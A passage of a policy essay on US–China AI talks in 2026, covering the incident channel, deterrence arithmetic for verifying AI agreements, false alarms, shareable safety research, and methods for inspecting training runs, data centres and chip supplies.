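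A specific American lead in a dangerous ability probably did make Beijing more willing to talk, and China's reaction to Mythos is some evidence of this. Lee says Beijing was sceptical at first but came to fear that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, while Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems remained exposed. This gave China a strong reason to discuss misuse and crisis communication.

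China may have become easier to negotiate with on AI as it caught up. The Economist notes that China has long resisted negotiating with the United States in areas where it thinks it is behind. On nuclear arms control, for example, Beijing has said that countries with much larger arsenals should reduce theirs first. An adviser to the Chinese government told the magazine that Beijing may no longer feel the need to link AI talks to chips, because Chinese companies have released so many impressive models since April.

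The timing also weakens Bessent's argument. The American lead was probably larger in May 2024, when the Geneva talks went badly. According to the Fudan analysts, by March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers. The analysts take Bessent's phrase "the two AI superpowers" as a sign that Washington now accepts China as a peer.

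Bessent could reply that average scores hide the few abilities that matter most, and that no Chinese company had an equivalent of Mythos. That is fair, but it supports a narrower claim than his. China may be willing to discuss defence against a tool it lacks, but much less willing to accept limits that would stop it from building one. A lead can also make the leader less interested in safety. Trump has used the American lead as a reason to avoid guardrails, so a bigger lead might make China more willing to negotiate but keep the United States from offering anything.

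### What the 2026 agreements change

The September texts weaken the claim that each side dismisses the other's concern about safety. Beijing accepted an American proposal for an incident channel without getting any relief from chip restrictions, so it evidently either did not see the proposal as a trap or thought the trap would do no harm. But the agreement is much weaker evidence of how Beijing would react to a proposal that restricted its companies, such as a pause in training new models.

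The agreements do little to reduce the expectation of cheating, because neither government has yet made a promise about AI development that it could gain from secretly breaking. The incident channel will get a small test if a Chinese or American AI agent causes damage abroad and only its own government knows where it came from. Until something like that happens, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the channel has created any trust.

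The evidence is mixed on whether promises last when the political mood changes. Beijing did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting over the November chip rule, though it easily could have. Trump also moved toward China's position. In September he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", but on 20 November he said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs reports. Such a quick change is encouraging for the talks but does little for Trump's reputation for reliability, since he could change his mind again. The dialogue's first deadline also seems to have passed without a dedicated session.

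No one will know whether the promises can survive a change of leader until at least January 2029, when Trump's term ends. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, told DigiChina that the new trade and investment boards might not increase trust but could make it harder for either side to wreck the truce arbitrarily. The AI dialogue would need the same kind of permanent staff and regular meetings to have that effect. At present, a new American president could end it by not arranging the next session, as happened to the Geneva talks.

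## Could an agreement work without trust?

Two governments that expect each other to cheat can still keep a deal if each has a good chance of catching the other. An agreement to limit advanced AI would especially need ways to detect cheating. When an interviewer asked Vice President Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on monitoring data centres, quotes his answer as a reason to work on verification.

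### When can checking replace trust?

A simple calculation shows how much checking a deal needs. Suppose a government gains g by cheating in secret and loses L if the other side catches it, which happens with probability p. On average, cheating brings it (1 − p) × g − p × L. If keeping the deal counts as zero, honesty pays better when

p > g / (g + L)

If a government would gain 3 by cheating undetected and lose 9 if caught, it should keep the deal when the chance of discovery is above 3/12, or 25 percent, however little the two sides trust each other. If a secret project could produce a decisive lead worth 27, the same penalty would deter cheating only when the chance of discovery was above 75 percent.

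These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can put a reliable value on a secret lead in AI. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a country gets what it wants before anyone finds out, or cheats only because it believes the other side already has. The loss is uncertain too, because it depends on whether the other side is willing to punish a violation.

Better checks can also make new deals possible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that new ways of checking missiles late in the Cold War made more agreements realistic and eventually helped produce the 1987 missile treaty.

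### The cost of false alarms

Checks also make mistakes. Suppose a deal covers 1,000 companies and 10 percent of them cheat. If the checks catch 80 percent of the 100 cheats and wrongly flag 10 percent of the 900 honest companies, they raise 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones. Only 47 percent of the alarms are right, so a government that punished every flagged company would punish more honest companies than cheats. If only 1 percent of the companies cheated, about 7 percent of alarms would be right with the same error rates.

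False alarms also weaken the reason to comply. If an honest government had a 10 percent chance of suffering the full penalty anyway, the threshold in the first example would rise from 25 to 32.5 percent.

A second check on the flagged companies would make the alarms much more reliable. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would confirm 64 cheats and 9 honest companies, so 88 percent of the remaining alarms would be right. However, 36 cheats would escape instead of 20. Real checks may also make the same mistakes, for instance if an unusual but legal program confuses both. These numbers are also invented, but they show why an alarm should lead to questions before sanctions.

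*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a series of steps for ambiguous cases. The inspecting side would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the specific site, then demand more intrusive checks there. It would ask for a temporary shutdown of the computers or impose a partial penalty only after those steps.

### Which safety research can rivals share?

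Some safety research would help a rival build better weapons or products. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers made chatbots safer but also much more useful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for areas where this risk is small. They considered whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities everywhere, reveal secrets, help the rival catch up, or give it a chance to do harm.

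| Area | Example | Main danger of sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | A partner learns about the other's hardware, or hides a flaw in the checking software that lets it fake compliance |
| Shared procedures | A common definition of an AI incident | Each country pushes standards that suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | A joint research computer | A partner uses it to build stronger AI |
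| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack | The tests reveal weak points in a country's networks, or ways to get more out of a model |

They judged verification and shared procedures the easier areas. Evaluations are harder partly because testers want to see the best a model can do, and the methods that bring this out can also improve products. One early method was to tell models to "think step by step", which improved their answers on many tasks. Developers later built the instruction into some products. A tester who shares a method like this with a rival may be helping the rival build a better product.

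The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Few AI safety methods are as easy to explain without revealing how the systems they protect work, but methods for confirming facts that both sides already know come fairly close.

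Bucknall and colleagues compared risks but not benefits, so an area can rank as safe and still achieve little. Verification research has a clear use, though, and Chinese and Western scholars have begun to do it together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which appeared five days after the Shenzhen summit, explores what the two countries could verify jointly and where the limits are. Lu Chuanying, one of its co-authors, has also taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

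### Who would exchange testing practice?

On 10 November, Bessent proposed an exchange of "best practices" for testing models before release, The Straits Times reported. That could mean sharing test procedures or sharing the tests themselves. Officials could safely describe when a developer must run tests, who reviews the results and what result should delay a release. They would be much less willing to share the questions they use to test whether a model can help make a virus.

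The obvious American body to hold technical talks with China is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department created it in June 2025 by renaming and refocusing the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI is meant to make voluntary testing agreements with developers, run unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and assess foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. The department also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, so it would meet Chinese officials as both a tester and an advocate for American companies. Because its agreements are voluntary, CAISI could describe good practice to Beijing but couldn't promise that American developers would follow it.

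The China AI Safety and Development Association has a looser mandate and does no testing of its own. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry. According to Bucknall and colleagues, CAICT has published voluntary safety commitments that several leading Chinese developers signed. But the association has no known power over developers, and one of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, builds models itself.

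China's internet regulator can hold back an AI service, but it focuses mainly on content and may not have looked for dangerous abilities. Even so, an exchange that left it out would miss the Chinese officials best placed to act on the results.

As a modest first step, each side could test the same open-weight models separately and compare results. Both could download Kimi K3 and an American model, so neither would need an account with a rival company or risk an accusation of distillation. They could start by checking whether an agent stays within the permissions its user gives it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest testing for false or biased content, which would also reveal few secrets. But that might be one of the worst places for Washington and Beijing to start, because they disagree about which political answers are biased.

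### Checking a training run

Limits on AI development would require much more than an exchange of methods. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors would have to confirm that the work a country declares is real and follows the rules, and that the country is not doing other large-scale work in secret.

Suppose both countries agree that developers must test any very large model before releasing it, and a company in Hangzhou trains one. Combining the methods of Baker and colleagues with those of Harack and colleagues, the check could work like this:

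1. The company declares its large groups of AI chips and keeps records of the training, including the code, the data and saved versions of the model.
2. During the training it gives inspectors a short code computed from each record. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but it will no longer match if the company alters the record later.
3. The company then takes the records to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together. Computers there repeat randomly chosen parts of the training and check that the results roughly match.
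4. The same computers run the safety tests. Inspectors learn only whether the model passed, and the company never sees the questions.
5. Power meters at the company's own site show whether its chips did much more work than the declared training needed.

No neutral data centre of this kind appears to exist yet, but some of the technology does. Some leading AI chips offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties run a program on their private data without revealing it to each other. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which Britain's AI Security Institute used it for safety tests with Anthropic. They also expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions, which makes them unsuitable for a deal between two major powers.

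The main verification methods differ in what they can detect and what information they reveal. The table draws on Baker and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which rates the feasibility of many methods.

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Little alone, but gives inspectors claims to check | Possible now | Location and size of sites |
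| Monitoring built into chips | What each chip has been running | Partly available but probably hackable; new features would take years | Possible back doors from the chip's maker |
| Devices on network cables | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Months to years, with unsolved problems | Traffic, unless a secure computer analyses it |
| Power meters | Large amounts of undeclared work at a known site | Needs development; imprecise | Little about the model itself |
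| Inspectors and cameras | People moving, adding or tampering with chips | Less than two years for monitoring entrances and perimeters | Site security and hardware |
| Intelligence, including satellites | Hidden sites and false declarations | In use now | Sources and methods, if a government shows its evidence |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false records | Largely ready | Trade secrets, and the informant's identity |

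Estimates of readiness differ most for devices outside the chips. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might design, build and install some of them in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, saying a precise system might need a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions, and the strongest versions would require new hardware next to the chips. The shorter estimate seems more plausible for a trial at a few sites than for two whole countries.

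The paper that quotes Vance proposes monitoring only the link between a data centre and the outside world. Its method does not require processors that both countries trust, so it would avoid a difficult argument over whose chips to use. Beijing has already questioned Nvidia about whether the H20 has hidden functions.

Some proposals use simpler rules where monitoring is too weak. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would slow the connections between chips so that the chips could answer users' questions but not easily train a large model. Any chips that inspectors still could not check would have to stay switched off. This would be extremely expensive for AI companies, but the proposal shows that a deal would not require perfect monitoring tools.

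Export enforcement could provide practice with some of these tools. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check where a chip is by measuring how quickly it responds to trusted servers in known places. A signal takes time to travel, so a fast reply shows that the chip is near the server. The method is new but not invasive. Beijing might still dislike it, because a tool introduced to enforce American restrictions would be hard to present later as neutral.

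### Starting with biological weapons

Roytburg reported that Amodei's plan was to begin with a ban on AI-made biological weapons and attempt mutual verification only afterwards. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that he also asked the Council for ways to verify what models can do and for common testing standards.

The ban is a sensible place to start because a country would gain little from cheating. A biological attack could spread back to the country that launched it. If the gain from cheating is 0.5 and the loss is still 9, the first calculation gives a threshold of about 5 percent.

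Both countries already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids them to develop biological weapons, with or without AI. An AI agreement would mainly add a duty to stop AI companies' models from helping other people make such weapons. The convention has no inspection system, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft that would have created one, partly because it feared inspections would expose military and commercial secrets.

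Verifying an agreement would be harder than reaching one politically. To find out whether a model could help someone make a virus, testers need questions based on dangerous knowledge, and these are among the tests that governments least want to share. The neutral data centre would suit such tests because each side could keep its questions secret. But an open-weight model that passed could still become dangerous, because users can retrain it or remove its safeguards after release.

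A secret state weapons programme would be even harder to find, because it might use an ordinary model on a few computers. The two governments could more easily verify a narrower promise that developers will run an agreed test and will not release a model that fails it.

### Could a country hide its computers?

Baker and colleagues point out that a system's chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at its weakest point. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 10 percent of hidden data centres, a government that wanted to cheat would build a hidden data centre, and the chance of discovery would be 10 percent, well below the 25 percent in the first example.

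Large data centres are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that outsiders can usually find one with computing power equal to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a data centre draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look odd on a fairly small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

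The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out secret sites of up to 100,000 H100s. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, but about a million could still be unaccounted for.

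Smaller sites matter as well. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on only 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. V3 is now far behind the frontier. A secret project of that size probably could not overtake the leading companies, but it could still produce a model that broke a strict limit.

The best way to deal with hidden chips is to track the supply of new ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory those chips need. If inspectors followed each new chip from the factory, a hidden stock would slowly become outdated. Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect this supply chain to become less concentrated soon. But China is trying to build its own, partly because of American export controls, and inspectors could not follow Chinese-made chips without Beijing's help.

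### What if AI needs fewer chips?

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware, so a limit based on computing power weakens every year. The research behind those algorithms is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The study found that developers had worked out around half of these techniques with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

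Two facts make the problem less hopeless. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a larger computer that is harder to hide. The number of people who can advance the frontier is also small, probably in the tens of thousands, and any of them might reveal secret work. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models.

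Scher therefore ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects. The American securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for AI, along with asylum for informants and their families.

This method would probably work better in the United States than in China. An American engineer can go to a journalist or a member of Congress, though they might lose their job. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a state project could face prosecution for espionage. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between inspectors and staff to make staff harder to silence, but Beijing would have to allow them. Without meetings like these, China would probably catch American cheating more often than the United States caught Chinese cheating, and Washington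 would have good reason to call the deal unequal.

AI may also reduce the number of possible informants. Scher expects AI systems to do much or all of AI research by the time any such treaty is in force, and an AI agent is easier to copy and hide than a scientist. But governments might monitor agents more closely than would be ethical with people.

Baker and colleagues accept that no system could hold back a given ability forever. They think verification should cover only the most advanced models, which would give governments time to prepare before others could build equally capable ones. On that view, an agreement on cyberattacks could succeed even if it lasted only three years, as long as hospitals and power companies used the time to fix their software.

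### Would inspectors be spies?

Inspectors in a data centre would see what hardware it uses and how its owners protect it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors could also learn the centre's vulnerabilities. Because the two governments trust each other's motives so little, each would assume that the other's inspectors had bad intentions.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the Soviet Union also resisted inspections on its territory, and that the arms agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. For AI, the paper suggests trial inspections at only the largest sites. Inspectors might open a few randomly chosen racks to check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment, without looking at the models.

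Governments can also limit what inspectors learn in other ways. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members flew over each other's territory with cameras whose resolution they had all agreed in advance. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspecting the data centres does not expose the equipment. Publishing the designs of checking devices and paying people to find flaws in them would make back doors harder to hide.

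These answers are reasonably good for commercial data centres but not for weapons. Harack and colleagues expect that five years of serious work could make rules for data centres verifiable. They rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI in weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same effort, because no military would let a rival examine its software closely enough. The promise on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen is therefore one of the hardest to check.

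A right to inspect can also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member country, but no government has ever done so, Scher notes. Governments may fear a hostile response, or embarrassment if the search finds nothing. An AI agreement could avoid some of this by making inspections routine, as they are at American nuclear power plants, where inspectors work full time.

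### What would a cheat have to lose?

Detecting violations won't deter them unless consequences follow. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, including abandoning the limits in turn, imposing sanctions or export controls, and even attacking data centres. A threat to cut off advanced chips is weaker against a country that already cannot buy most of them, and Chinese threats to restrict rare earths become weaker once American companies find other suppliers.

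A deal would be stronger if it gave each country something valuable that it would lose by cheating. China might get a regular supply of better chips, at sites open to inspection, and the United States might get dependable access to Chinese minerals.
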